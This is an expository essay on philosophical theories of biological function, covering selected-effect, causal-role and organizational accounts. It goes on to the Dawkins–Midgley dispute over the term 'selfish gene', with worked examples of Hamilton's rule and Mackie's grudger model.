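A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On the selected-effect account, pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not, because of something like the following history. Early animals varied in how well their hearts moved blood. Those with better circulation left more young, which inherited hearts like their parents'. All these hearts made a noise, so noisy hearts spread too. But a silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as far, and a noisy one that pumped badly would not have spread. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *of* thumping hearts but selection *for* pumping.

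An account of function needs to include past selection because an effect can be beneficial without being a function. A doctor who hears a heart murmur may save the patient's life, so if every contribution to health were a function, making sounds would be a function of the heart. But hearts spread long before there were doctors, so this benefit can't explain why hearts were selected.

Cummins thought biologists mention a part's function to explain what the whole can do. Other philosophers had used functions to explain why the part exists, which he considered a question for evolution and genetics. He compared the whole to a factory assembly line, which can build a product because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but their function on the line is whichever of these we mention to explain how the line builds the product.

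He defines function relative to an explanation of this kind. The function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *G*, when *x* can do *F* in *s* and *A* adequately explains how *s* can do *G* partly by appeal to that ability. For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, *F* is pumping, and *G* is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. This kind of function, called a causal-role function, depends on how the parts work together now, so the heart would have the same function if the animal had come into existence yesterday.

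It is less obvious how Cummins can deny that making the thump is a function of the heart. He considered the objection himself. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, together these make up a "circulatory noise", and the heart gives the noise its beat, so making the beat seems to be a function of the heart. He answered that such an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability of the whole and different from it in kind, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. Explaining a noise by smaller noises achieves very little. He admitted that this is a matter of degree, and accepted that if psychologists used the thump to explain some mental capacity, it would not even sound odd to call the heart a noise-maker.

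### Does selection explain why the heart is there?

Philosophers commonly judge these accounts by whether a function explains why the trait exists, whether the account separates functions from lucky accidents, and whether it allows for malfunction.

The selected-effect account does better at explaining why a trait exists, if selection can explain this at all. When Tim Caro and colleagues argued in 2014 that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes instead of plain coats. On the selected-effect account, they succeed if they have the history right. Cummins denied that any explanation of this kind could succeed. He compared it to explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow, which lets you calculate the height but doesn't cause it.

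His argument about evolution used the contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water from freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms). Some marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is the opposite. Presumably both kinds have the chamber for the same reason, so that reason can't be to expel excess water. More generally, he argued, whether an organism has a part depends on the genetic plan it inherited, and plans change by mutation, which occurs regardless of what is useful. Selection can remove bad plans, but it can't change them.

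This seems right about an individual zebra, which has stripes because of its genes and its development. But Caro asked about zebras in general, and what selection removes affects which plans are common. *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, a reply to Cummins, argues that a structure's function can therefore help explain causally why the structure is present, even in evolved organisms. Neander went further and gave selection a creative role. If a valve needs two mutations and the first is useful by itself, selection can spread the first through a population of a million. The second then has a million chances, instead of a handful, to occur in an organism that already has the first. Sober saw selection instead as a filter on variations that arise independently. Caro's explanation works on either view. The marine protozoans suggest only that a structure can persist after the use that spread it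 has ended.

### Accidents and breakdowns

Zebra stripes also entertain people on safari. On the selected-effect account this is an accident, since no zebra has stripes because its ancestors entertained tourists. The causal-role account distinguishes functions from accidents less strictly. If someone wants to explain how a national park earns its income, entertaining visitors is a function of the stripes relative to that explanation. A part can also have a function in causing disease or death, relative to an analysis of how it contributes to them. Some philosophers consider this permissiveness a virtue, since pathologists do explain diseases this way. Others think it departs from what biologists normally mean by "function".

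The accounts differ most over malfunction. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood to keep its owner alive. On the selected-effect account, its function is still to pump, because its function depends on its ancestry, which the hole doesn't change. The heart is defective because it has a function it cannot perform. On the causal-role account, a heart that cannot pump lacks the function of pumping. A major theme of Millikan's defence is that accounts without history fail in such cases. Cummins, however, rejected the demand that a theory of function explain malfunction, and the philosophers Paul Davies and Arno Wouters later denied that malfunction matters much to how biologists attribute functions. Their claim may be true of much laboratory work, but it is hard to believe of medicine.

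Davies also argued that the selected-effect account fails this test on its own terms. If a heart is by definition something that pumps blood, then an organ that can't pump is not a heart and so can't be a defective one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answered in 2017 by adding a structural condition for being a heart. A surgeon recognises a failing heart by where it is and how it is built, so the addition seems harmless.

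### What the plankton are after and what the swimming is for

We can know from the history of selection what a behaviour is for and still not know what the animal is aiming at. For example, the goal of Wright's plankton is constant light, although light itself does them little good.

Water fleas (*Daphnia*) swim downward when light brightens, and they do so more strongly when the water contains chemical traces of fish. This fits Okasha's suggestion that the benefit is avoiding predators better than Wright's suggestion that it is oxygen, because fish that hunt by sight are dangerous in bright water. If Okasha is right, selection kept the response to light because it kept the animals away from fish, and its selected-effect function is to avoid being eaten.

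In a tank with a lamp and no fish, the water fleas achieve the goal without performing the function. In a lake where the only predator hunts in the dark by smell, they would reach the right level of light and be eaten there. Selection acts on histories of success and failure, but the animal has to act on a cue it can detect, and it follows that cue even when doing so no longer brings the benefit. Knowing a behaviour's function, even with certainty, is therefore not enough to identify its goal.

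### Harvey and the swamp

Defining function by selection makes it depend on a theory that nobody had until the nineteenth century, but William Harvey identified the heart's chief function in 1616. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, conclude that on the selected-effect account, Harvey mistook the heart's present effects for the reason hearts exist and was lucky that the two coincide.

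Millikan replied to such objections that her definition was a theoretical one, like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, and not an analysis of what anybody has in mind. People identified water for thousands of years without knowing what made it water, and Harvey could identify a function without knowing what made it one. But Neander thought conceptual analysis did have a place in the philosophy of science, so long as it analysed the concept biologists have now, in which case it doesn't matter what Harvey meant. It also seems wrong to call Harvey lucky. An organ that does one difficult thing well, in one species after another, is good evidence of what selection kept it for, and Harvey had that evidence even though he could not have said why it was evidence.

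In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself created by coincidence when lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and rearranges its molecules. Davidson was interested in whether the copy would have thoughts, but the case also raises a problem for theories of function. Swampman's heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did but has no ancestors. On the selected-effect account, it therefore has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

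Defenders of the selected-effect account generally accept this. They reply that a theoretical definition has to fit the organisms biologists study, just as a liquid that merely looked like water would be no objection to defining water as H₂O. That is a fair answer to the Swampman case, but García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a more realistic one, in which a mutation gives a single animal a new organ that helps it from the start. On the selected-effect account, the organ has no function until the next generation. In the meantime, one can still say that it is useful and that it has a causal-role function, as Swampman's heart does from its first beat. One cannot say that the organ exists because of what it does, but for a brand-new organ that claim would be false. The account therefore rules out some ordinary ways of speaking, but no explanation worth keeping.

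### Traits that change their use, and traits that never had one

Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped them fly. If every effect that selection ever favoured counts as a function, then ostrich wings are for flying and the eyes of blind cavefish are for seeing. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for existing traits that organisms put to a new use. They thought the older word, "pre-adaptation", implied that the trait had evolved in preparation for its later use. Exaptation also covers traits that selection had never favoured before they became useful.

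Peter Godfrey-Smith's answer, in 1994, was to count only recent history. On this view, a trait's functions are the effects that explain "the recent maintenance of the trait under natural selection". If a feather spread because it kept the bird warm, but selection now maintains it because it helps the bird fly, its function is to help the bird fly. An ostrich wing has lost that function, though it may have others. Paul Griffiths suggested defining the recent period as one long enough for the trait to have noticeably shrunk or decayed if it had been contributing nothing.

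That rule is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the period, and for most traits nobody has made one. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder complained in 1994 that claims about past selection are often too vague to test. In palaeontology, for example, researchers usually cannot determine the forces of selection on an extinct animal. They can often infer from the shape of a jaw what it could bite, which is a causal-role function, but may never learn what selection favoured it for. Cummins had a related worry. If pigeons lived somewhere with plenty of food and no predators, flying might only waste energy, but he thought we would still say that their wings are for flying, and anatomists would still want to explain how they fly.

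By-products raise a different problem. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1979 about the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The spaces are left over from the arches, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think they were the purpose of the whole design. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists too often made the same mistake. They suggested, for instance, that the human chin results from how different parts of the jaw grow, in which case it would be pointless to ask what the chin is for.

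Their criticism is good, but it applies to careless research and not to the selected-effect account. Defining functions by past selection does not require believing that every trait has one. The definition also makes their complaint precise. Calling the chin a by-product means that selection did not favour it for any effect of its own, so the claim that it has a function is a historical one that may turn out to be false. A plausible story about a trait's usefulness is not enough to show that the trait spread for that reason.

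### Selection that changes direction

In a 2022 paper, Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that evolution is seldom as simple as most of the examples so far, which assume that an effect is either good for its bearers or not. Whether a trait helps often depends on how common it is. Suppose that a trait gives its bearers two extra offspring per hundred when one animal in ten has it and two fewer per hundred when half of them have it, with the difference changing evenly in between. Selection then favours the trait below a frequency of three in ten and opposes it above that. At three in ten the trait gives no advantage, yet it persists. Traits and environments can also change each other, so a trait's present advantage can depend on how it changed its surroundings in the past. Christie and colleagues allowed that a selected effect can explain the trait in some simple cases, but they thought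 such cases too few to support a general theory of function.

Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if populations usually settle at a stable balance, as the population in the example would. If the trait became rarer than three in ten, its effect would become advantageous and bring the frequency back up, so the effect helps to explain why the trait is present at that frequency. This reply works less well where there is no stable balance. Among side-blotched lizards in California, three kinds of male each become common in turn over several years, because each does well against one of the others and badly against the third.

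In a 2022 reply, Garson questioned whether the explanation has to be complete. Philosophers have been asking for two thousand years how a thing's effects can explain why it exists. He thinks citing a recent or partial contribution to fitness is often enough to answer that question, even if the full explanation is longer. That seems right if the question is whether functions are scientifically legitimate. But a biologist who wants to predict the traits of next year's lizards will need the full explanation, and "function" will be a small part of it.

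García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a different objection. They describe selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through but does no physical work, while an organism must work constantly to avoid falling apart. They argue that a theory defining function by selection therefore leaves out both the work and the benefit to the organism. They are right that past selection does not keep blood moving, but the selection theory was never meant to explain that, and the causal-role account already explains it.

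### Accounts without ancestors

Some philosophers have tried to explain why a part exists and how it can malfunction without appealing to earlier generations. In organizational accounts, which Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have developed, a part has a function when its activity helps to maintain the organization of the whole system, and the system in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, circulates blood that carries oxygen to every tissue, including the heart muscle. A heart therefore exists this afternoon partly because it was pumping this morning. This explanation uses only earlier causes and later effects, and it gives Swampman's heart a function as soon as his blood has circulated a few times.

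This is Wright's formula with a different process behind the "because", and it faces the same kind of counterexample. A candle flame, for instance, melts the wax that keeps it burning. Defenders exclude the flame by requiring several different parts that each depend on the others, which a flame does not have. Reproduction is harder to handle. Cummins mentioned certain salmon that die as a result of their sex organs' activity. Those organs surely have a function, but it cannot be to maintain the salmon. An organizational theorist can reply that the system includes the next generation, but according to Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez (2016), the theory then has the same structure as Wright's account and is no longer a rival to it.

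Other philosophers define functions by what a trait is disposed to do from now on. In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a trait's function is an effect that tends to help its bearer survive in its natural habitat. They describe their account as related to goal theories such as Boorse's, which define functions as contributions to an organism's goals. Boorse's theory is attractive because it connects functions directly with goals. But it needs an independent account of what an organism's goals are, and few philosophers would want to rely on one after Bedau's examples of pendulums and magnets.

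### How much philosophers agree on

Many philosophers have concluded that "function" has at least two legitimate senses. *How to be a function pluralist*, by Garson, illustrates them with two studies. Caro's paper on zebra stripes is about why the stripes evolved. In a 2015 paper on the function of butterfly eyespots, Kathleen Prudic and colleagues emphasised that they only wanted to show how eyespots help butterflies survive today, by drawing a predator's attack away from the vital organs. Both papers use the word correctly, and an account of how a trait helps an animal now could be right even if the trait evolved for a different reason.

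A simple version of pluralism assigns selected-effect functions to evolutionary biology and causal-role functions to fields such as physiology and neuroscience. Garson thinks this division is too neat, for two reasons. The first, which he takes from Neander, is that no two hearts are quite alike and a textbook can't describe them all, so it describes a heart whose parts all work as they should. That description relies on the idea of proper function, even if the chapter never mentions evolution. The second is that selection also happens inside bodies, for example among antibodies, so immunologists may be talking about selected effects without talking about evolution.

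The ambiguity can cause disputes among biologists. In 2012 a research consortium, ENCODE, announced that over 80 per cent of human DNA is functional, when many biologists believed that most of it was junk. The consortium had counted DNA as functional if it showed certain biochemical activity. Critics objected that a stretch of DNA can be active even if selection has not kept it for anything, much as a heart makes a thumping sound that selection did not favour. In a 2014 reply, members of the consortium accepted that there are two notions of function and argued, reasonably, that molecular biology needs both.

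Twenty years after Wright's paper, "Functions: Consensus Without Unity" (Godfrey-Smith 1993) described philosophers as converging. Thirty years later, García-Valdecasas and Deacon argued that the selected-effect theory is wrong, but still called it the most widely accepted etiological account of function. Both descriptions seem fair. Most people who want functions to explain why traits exist look to past selection. Philosophers also widely agree that biologists often use "function" in something more like Cummins's sense. They still disagree about whether malfunction is part of the concept, how far back to look, and whether an account of function could appeal to organisation instead of history.

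### Learning as a source of new functions

Almost everything above concerns things that reproduce. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), Garson argues that this restriction is arbitrary. He defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait either to reproduce more than its alternatives in a population (differential reproduction) or to last longer than they did (differential retention).

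Trial-and-error learning is the familiar example. A rat in a cage runs about, jumps and pulls a lever. Pulling the lever produces a food pellet, and the rat comes to pull it more often. We can explain why the rat does that by saying that it produces food, which is an effect of earlier pulls. Millikan had already allowed that such learning creates functions, because she regarded each new pull as a copy of earlier ones. Garson finds it more natural to say that a disposition to pull the lever outlasted its competitors, without any copying.

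Garson's main evidence comes from synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. Synapses compete, although they don't have offspring. In most cats, many cells in the part of the brain that handles vision respond to both eyes. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found in the 1960s that if one eye of a kitten is covered from birth, then within a few months most of those cells respond only to the open eye, and they stay that way after the cover comes off. In kittens with both eyes covered, the cells went on responding to both. Disuse alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, and the active connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. On Garson's account, the surviving connections have acquired the function of carrying information from that eye, because doing so caused them to survive.

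Garson argues that anyone who accepts the selected-effect account because it passes the three tests has to accept this extension too. The kitten's synapses are there because of what they did, we can tell that effect from accidental ones, and a synapse that later stops transmitting has failed at something. Millikan could reach much the same result in another way. The brain's ability to select synapses evolved to fit the animal to its circumstances, and on her view whatever that ability produces in the normal way has a "derived" function. Garson thinks this is needlessly roundabout. On his own version, a brain may be working properly by the standard of what it has learned and badly by the standard of what evolution favoured, a consequence he welcomes.

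An obvious objection is that this account gives functions to too many things, since many things outlast their neighbours. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness is *for* resisting the waves. Garson answers that the rocks are not a population, because how long one lasts makes no difference to the others. Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, which grind against each other. He replied with a measure of how closely the members of a group affect one another, which is the number of pairs that interact divided by the number of possible pairs. When ten rocks are stacked in a pyramid, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and after two weeks only one is still connected. The figure there is close to 1, because one cell can keep its connection only if the others lose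 theirs.

Rocks rolling down a mountain together can all collide with one another, so numbers alone don't distinguish them from the nerve cells on a muscle fibre. The philosopher Peter Schulte has suggested that the difference is competition. A hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one and wears itself away a little in the process, whereas the nerve cells compete for a place that only one can keep.

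This limits how much learning the extension covers. Many synapses change by Hebb's rule, under which two nerve cells that are often active together become more likely to be active together again. Garson holds that this strengthening creates no new function by itself, because nothing competes and so nothing is selected, although it may amplify an existing function. Anyone who wants to apply his account to artificial neural networks, whose training also adjusts connection strengths, will have to identify what competes within them.

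## 1976 to 1983: the dispute over the selfish gene

In 1976, three years after Larry Wright's paper on functions, the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene*, a book about evolution for general readers. Philosophers and biologists have disagreed ever since about whether "selfish" was a harmless technical term or a bad mistake. Dawkins's biological argument doesn't depend on the word, so this section starts with that argument.

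### How a selfish gene can produce an unselfish animal

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. At first it is hard to see how natural selection could favour this, since bees that held back would live longer. Biologists used to say, rather casually, that animals do such things for the good of the species. But if helpers and freeloaders live in the same group, the freeloaders get the benefits without the risks of helping and leave more offspring, so helping should die out, however good it is for the group.

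The biologist William Hamilton published a better answer in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene can spread by making its bearer help other animals that carry copies of it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful act when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins.

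Suppose a rare gene causes its bearers to give up one offspring so that a relative can have three more. We can count what happens to copies of the gene:

1. The offspring that the helper gives up would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so the act loses 0.5 copies on average.
2. A full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, and each of its extra offspring then has a one-half chance of inheriting it. Helping a sibling therefore adds 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 copies. The net gain is 0.25, and the gene spreads.
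3. Helping a cousin adds only 3 × ⅛ × ½, or about 0.19 copies. The net loss is about 0.31, and the gene dies out.

The chance that a parent passes on the gene is one half on both sides, so it cancels and leaves Hamilton's rule. For the sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up. For the cousin, it is 0.375, which is less. Giving up one offspring to help a cousin increases the expected number of copies of the gene only if the cousin gains more than eight offspring. The worker bee has few or no offspring of her own to lose, and the nest she defends is full of relatives.

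Animals don't have to do this calculation. A bird that feeds any chick that gapes in its nest will usually be feeding a relative, so selection can favour the habit even though the bird knows nothing about relatedness. Like the plankton that follow light, the bird responds to a cue, so it will also feed a cowbird chick if a cowbird has laid an egg in its nest.

Biologists often describe evolution from the animal's side, using "inclusive fitness", which measures an animal's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations, partly through its relatives. Dawkins thought following the gene was simpler and less confusing. He called genes "replicators" because they pass on copies of themselves, and called the bodies that carry them and die their "vehicles". This is the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George C. Williams had already set out in 1966. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence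 of Selfish Genes*, illustrated it with maternal care. Genes that make mothers look after their young tend to end up in living infants, while genes that make mothers neglect them tend to end up in dead ones, so the population fills up with genes for maternal care. He regarded this as essentially the same explanation as the one based on inclusive fitness.

There is no contradiction between a selfish gene and a devoted mother. In the Church Times in June 2026, the journalist Andrew Brown asked how DNA can be selfish if it neither knows nor cares about anything. Part of Dawkins's answer, as Brown explains it, is that a gene counts as "selfish" because it can cause "altruistic" behaviour in organisms.

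### A definition without motives

Dawkins defined "altruistic" and "selfish" by the effects of behaviour. An entity is altruistic if its behaviour increases the welfare of another such entity at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour does the opposite. By "welfare" he meant chances of survival. He stressed that these definitions were "behavioural, not subjective", and that he was not concerned with the psychology of motives.

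This definition excludes most of what people ordinarily mean by the words. It doesn't matter what the entity feels or intends, whether it can foresee the result, or whether it knows that anyone else exists. Dawkins wrote in 1981 that an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than would be best for it and so spared nearby saplings from its shade. Similarly, a man who sets a trap for his neighbour and falls into it himself has acted altruistically if this improves the neighbour's chances of survival.

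The definition covers "selfish" and "altruistic", but the book uses a lot of other purposive language. Dawkins claimed a licence to speak as if genes had conscious aims, so long as he could translate such talk back into respectable terms, and then asked what a single selfish gene is "trying to do". He translated the claim that genes try to increase their numbers to mean that the genes whose effects we see in the world tend to be those that behave in ways that increase their numbers.

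That translation removes the goal, because it describes which genes have survived and doesn't attribute to any of them an end state that its behaviour adjusts to reach. A salmon that meets an obstacle looks for another way upstream, but a gene whose effect stops being useful does not switch to another. It becomes rarer, and some other gene may spread in its place.

### Mackie's grudgers

The philosophical dispute began in 1978, when the philosopher J. L. Mackie published "The Law of the Jungle" in the journal *Philosophy*, recommending Dawkins's ideas to people who work on ethics. He was especially interested in a model of birds that need others to groom them. In the model, suckers groom every bird, cheats accept grooming but never return it, and grudgers groom any bird that has not previously refused to groom them.

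In an example with invented numbers, grooming takes 1 point from the groomer and gives the other bird 3, and each pair of birds meets ten times. Two grudgers each gain 2 points at every meeting, or 20 in all. A grudger that meets a cheat loses 1 and then stops helping, while the cheat gains 3. Two cheats get nothing from each other. If a fraction *p* of the population are grudgers and the rest are cheats, a grudger averages 20*p* − (1 − *p*) and a cheat averages 3*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/18, or just under 6 per cent. Above that frequency grudgers do better and take over, and below it cheats do.

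Mackie remarked that "a grudger is rather like you and me". He also criticized Socrates and Christ for advising people to return good for evil. He took this to be the suckers' strategy, and suckers endanger grudgers by helping cheats survive.

This provoked the philosopher Mary Midgley, whose paper *Gene-juggling* (1979) began, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She thought the model was absurd as an account of animals, because social animals groom their friends and relations, not all comers, and don't work out who will repay them. She argued that a community of grudgers could not live as chimpanzees do, citing Jane Goodall's observation that a chimpanzee will often follow a superior that has just attacked it, holding out a hand for a reassuring touch.

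Dawkins replied that all models are simplified, and that nobody objects when physicists imagine a train travelling at nearly the speed of light. A better reason to reject the objection about calculation is that an animal can behave as if it had calculated without having done so. A man who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, though he may not know what those are. Similarly, some large fish let small cleaner fish swim into their mouths to pick off parasites, and then let them leave instead of eating them. Both kinds of fish keep returning to the same places, so a large fish that spares its cleaner can use it again. Selection can favour sparing the cleaner even if no fish remembers a favour or expects one.

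Mackie may also have contributed something to biology that Midgley overlooked. If populations settle at either nearly all cheats or nearly all grudgers, groups will differ from one another much more than usual. Whole groups of cheats might then die out while groups of grudgers survive, giving group selection a real chance to work. Dawkins thought it was too early to say whether mathematical models would support this.

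### Whether the argument needs the personification

Midgley's most serious charge was that the book's argument depended on personifying genes. She admitted that Dawkins sometimes called this a metaphor, but she thought he made such disclaimers when challenged and then carried on as before, and that without the literal sense "he is bankrupt". On her reading, his central point was that human emotions are exclusively self-interested, and he had looked for a selfish motive in animals' genes because their behaviour refuted this.

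Mary Midgley argued that a scientific model is a carefully pruned metaphor. Biologists who speak of a "mechanism" in the body have dropped the idea that a mechanism needs a maker, and she argued that they must not bring that idea back for the sake of style. Everyone agrees that the term "selfish gene" must likewise drop the idea of conscious motive. Yet Midgley wrote that Dawkins can move from selfish genes to selfish people only by relying on that idea.

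This misdescribes the theory. Hamilton's arithmetic, which contains no motives, explains why a mother feeds her young without implying that she secretly does it for herself. Stangroom is right in *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* that Midgley confused levels of analysis, since we can't infer whether an animal is selfish from the fact that its genes are. He quotes Andrew Brown, who was usually sympathetic to Midgley, saying that any impartial reader of Dawkins's reply "will see that she misunderstood him".

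She also argued that the theory requires a separate gene for each piece of behaviour, when in fact genes work together in complicated ways. Dawkins replied, convincingly, that when geneticists speak of a gene "for" brown eyes, they mean that a difference in that gene determines whether the eyes are brown or some other colour, given a normal environment and the usual other genes. By that convention, there could even be a gene for reading, if another version of it reliably caused a brain defect that prevented people from learning to read. He compared genes to the words of a recipe, where changing one word may change the whole cake even though no crumb corresponds to that word. Natural selection also works on differences, so behaviour does not have to divide into separately inherited units for selection to act on it.

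Midgley had a stronger case against what the book said about people. Early in *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins compared genes that have survived for millions of years to successful Chicago gangsters, and a little later wrote, "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish". She called it "monstrously irresponsible" to tell people that they are essentially gangsters. Dawkins replied that the comparison was about genes, not people, and that he meant only that you can infer something about a man from the world in which he has prospered. He said he could equally have used a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England as his example.

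That deals with the gangster comparison, but not with "we are born selfish", which is plainly about people. On the behavioural definition, the sentence would mean that from birth people tend to improve their own chances of survival at the expense of others. The rest of the book gives no reason to believe that, and its long account of why selection favours care for relatives gives some reason to doubt it. The inference from selfish genes to selfish people looks plausible if we imagine the genes' character passing to the body they build, so the sentence relies on personifying genes even though the theory doesn't.

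### Whether a biologist may redefine "selfish"

Dawkins's main reply was that scientists may redefine words. He wrote that a philosopher could reasonably dislike his definition, but could not reasonably substitute her own and then call his statement nonsense. He asked why Midgley had not also told quantum physicists that fundamental particles cannot have charm. In physics, "charm" is a property of certain quarks and does not have its ordinary meaning.

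Midgley replied in 1983 with *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*. She apologized for the impatient tone of her first article and praised how well Dawkins explained biology, but said that her basic objections remained. She also separated the question of whether the usage was bad from that of what to do about a bad usage that already exists.

Mary Midgley objected to biologists' technical use of "selfish" because a restricted technical sense ought to be part of the word's normal meaning, and the normal meaning of "selfish" centres on motive. Her 1979 article had given the example of a robin driving intruders from his territory. "He is not selfish," she wrote, "he just wants the place clear." Biologists could have said "self-preserving", "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead.

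Those words might well have been better, but her standard is too strict a test of whether a usage is legitimate. It would rule out physicists' use of "charm" for a property of quarks. Botanists count bananas as berries but not strawberries, and everyday usage doesn't have to follow theirs. Once a writer has defined a word, we can judge sentences that use it by that definition, and some genes are selfish in Dawkins's sense. Her opening claim that genes cannot be selfish therefore does not refute his.

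People can't assume that conclusions they drew from a word's old meaning still follow from a new definition, though. If "selfish" means only that an entity promotes its own survival at the expense of others like it, nobody can infer from the word that the entity is ruthless, or that it would resist if we tried to stop it. Those claims need separate arguments. Redefining "selfish" also doesn't redefine related words.

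This causes trouble for the best-known sentence in the book, in which Dawkins called us "survival machines", or robot vehicles "blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". Midgley had assumed that he would defend it as a metaphor. He answered that he believed it to be the literal truth, provided that certain key words have the meanings biologists give them. She replied that he had discussed only "gene" and "selfish", when the words that needed attention were "machine", "vehicle" and "blindly programmed". She went too far in adding that only conscious agents can literally program anything, since Ernst Mayr had for years used "program" for something that natural selection produces. But she was right that the sentence contains several terms that Dawkins had not defined. Defining "selfish" did not make the sentence's meaning clear, since even a friendly later essay,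 *The two languages of science*, treats it as a striking image that Dawkins did not mean literally.

### What readers hear

Midgley's second question was whether a definition can control how people take a word. She thought that for a word as familiar as "selfish", giving a new definition and repeating it from time to time is far from enough. She suggested precautions for writers in this position:

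- Avoid emotive uses, and don't combine the word with others that fix it in the everyday sense, such as "ruthless selfishness".
- Take particular care before introducing the definition.
- Keep adding near-synonyms that take the heat out of the word.
- Avoid examples that could pass for examples of the everyday sense.
- "And, above all, do not use it in your title."

Dawkins had broken most of these rules. "Ruthless selfishness" comes two pages before the definition.

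This also gave her a better answer about the physicists' word "charm". Physicists can use it safely because nobody could read their sentences in the ordinary sense. Many of Dawkins's sentences about selfishness do make sense when read that way, and they then sound like psychological egoism, the view that people act only for their own benefit. She argued that kin selection refutes egoism, because animals that each pursued only their own safety would have died out once their young needed long and demanding care. She thought biologists had obscured their most important discovery about human nature by using language that suggested the opposite.

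Both sides had poor evidence about readers. Midgley's main example was Mackie, whom she accused in 1979 of welcoming support for egoism. By 1983 she accepted that he had drawn only very modest conclusions and had avoided the excesses of psychological egoism. Dawkins wrote that the many lay readers of his book seemed to have little trouble with the definition, but he had not counted them. Psychologists have since measured how purposive language affects readers.

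Still, there are signs that the old meaning keeps returning. Stangroom explains the technical sense correctly but then describes long-lived genes as "concerned only with their own survival", though genes have no concerns. In 2026 the historian Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that the gene's-eye view implies that traits such as aggression are hard-wired into people. The evolutionary biologist Coyne (2026) replied in *Nathaniel Comfort's misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50* that Dawkins had repeatedly denied that selfish genes must produce selfish or aggressive individuals, and called this one of the most common misunderstandings of the book. Coyne is right about what Dawkins wrote. But a professional historian of biology still reads this idea into the book after fifty years and repeated denials by Dawkins, which is some evidence for Midgley's point.

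The best evidence comes from Dawkins himself, who wrote in his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition in 2006 that the sentence about our being born selfish was misleading and asked readers to delete it mentally. He had slipped into the ordinary sense of "selfish" within a few pages of defining the word himself, so it is unreasonable to expect readers to do better. He also said that the word to stress in the title was "gene", and that he might have done better to take a publisher's suggestion and call the book *The Immortal Gene*. He mentioned *The Cooperative Gene* as another possibility. Oxford University Press reprinted that introduction in the fiftieth-anniversary edition of 2026, which still has the old title.

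Stangroom explains the hostility differently. He thinks many educated people are suspicious of evolutionary accounts of behaviour because they associate them with social Darwinism, the nineteenth-century doctrine that competition rightly rewards the fit and ruins the unfit. He acknowledges that Midgley had made much the same diagnosis. But he treats the suspicion as a fault in the readers, whereas she drew the more practical conclusion that writers who know what readers fear should choose their words accordingly.

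### Thinking like a gene, with a licence

The dispute does not show that biologists should stop imagining what a gene would want, though the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth thought they should be wary of doing so. In a 2006 review of a book about genes that spread at the expense of others in the same body, he complained of surprisingly anthropomorphic language and wrote that genes "do not 'want' anything". He added that evolution is a purely mechanistic process of changes in the frequencies of genetic variants.

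Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, accept that evolution is mechanistic but defend anthropomorphic language as a way of finding hypotheses. They took the phrase "licensed anthropomorphism" from the biologist Alan Grafen. A biologist first asks what she would do to maximize her chances of transmission if she were the gene. The anthropomorphism is licensed because she then builds a mathematical model to find out whether a gene with that effect would spread. The biologist John Maynard Smith described working this way. He was happy to think "If I was a gene, I would do so-and-so" if it gave him an idea, but then he wanted to write down the equations.

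The second step, building a model, matters because the first, imagining the gene's interests, can give the wrong answer. It can correctly identify which way a selection pressure acts without showing whether that pressure prevails. In many species females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so if the sexes are equally common, two-thirds of all X chromosomes are in females. A biologist who imagines being a gene on the X would therefore expect to do best by helping females, even at some cost to males. But in 2019 Patten modelled mutations that help one sex and harm the other, and found that on the X those that help males spread more easily. His model assumed that a male's single copy has as much effect as a female's two (dosage compensation). A male then gets the full benefit of a helpful mutation from one copy, while a female needs two copies to benefit as much. Steven Frank and Patten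 later showed that dropping this assumption can reverse the result.

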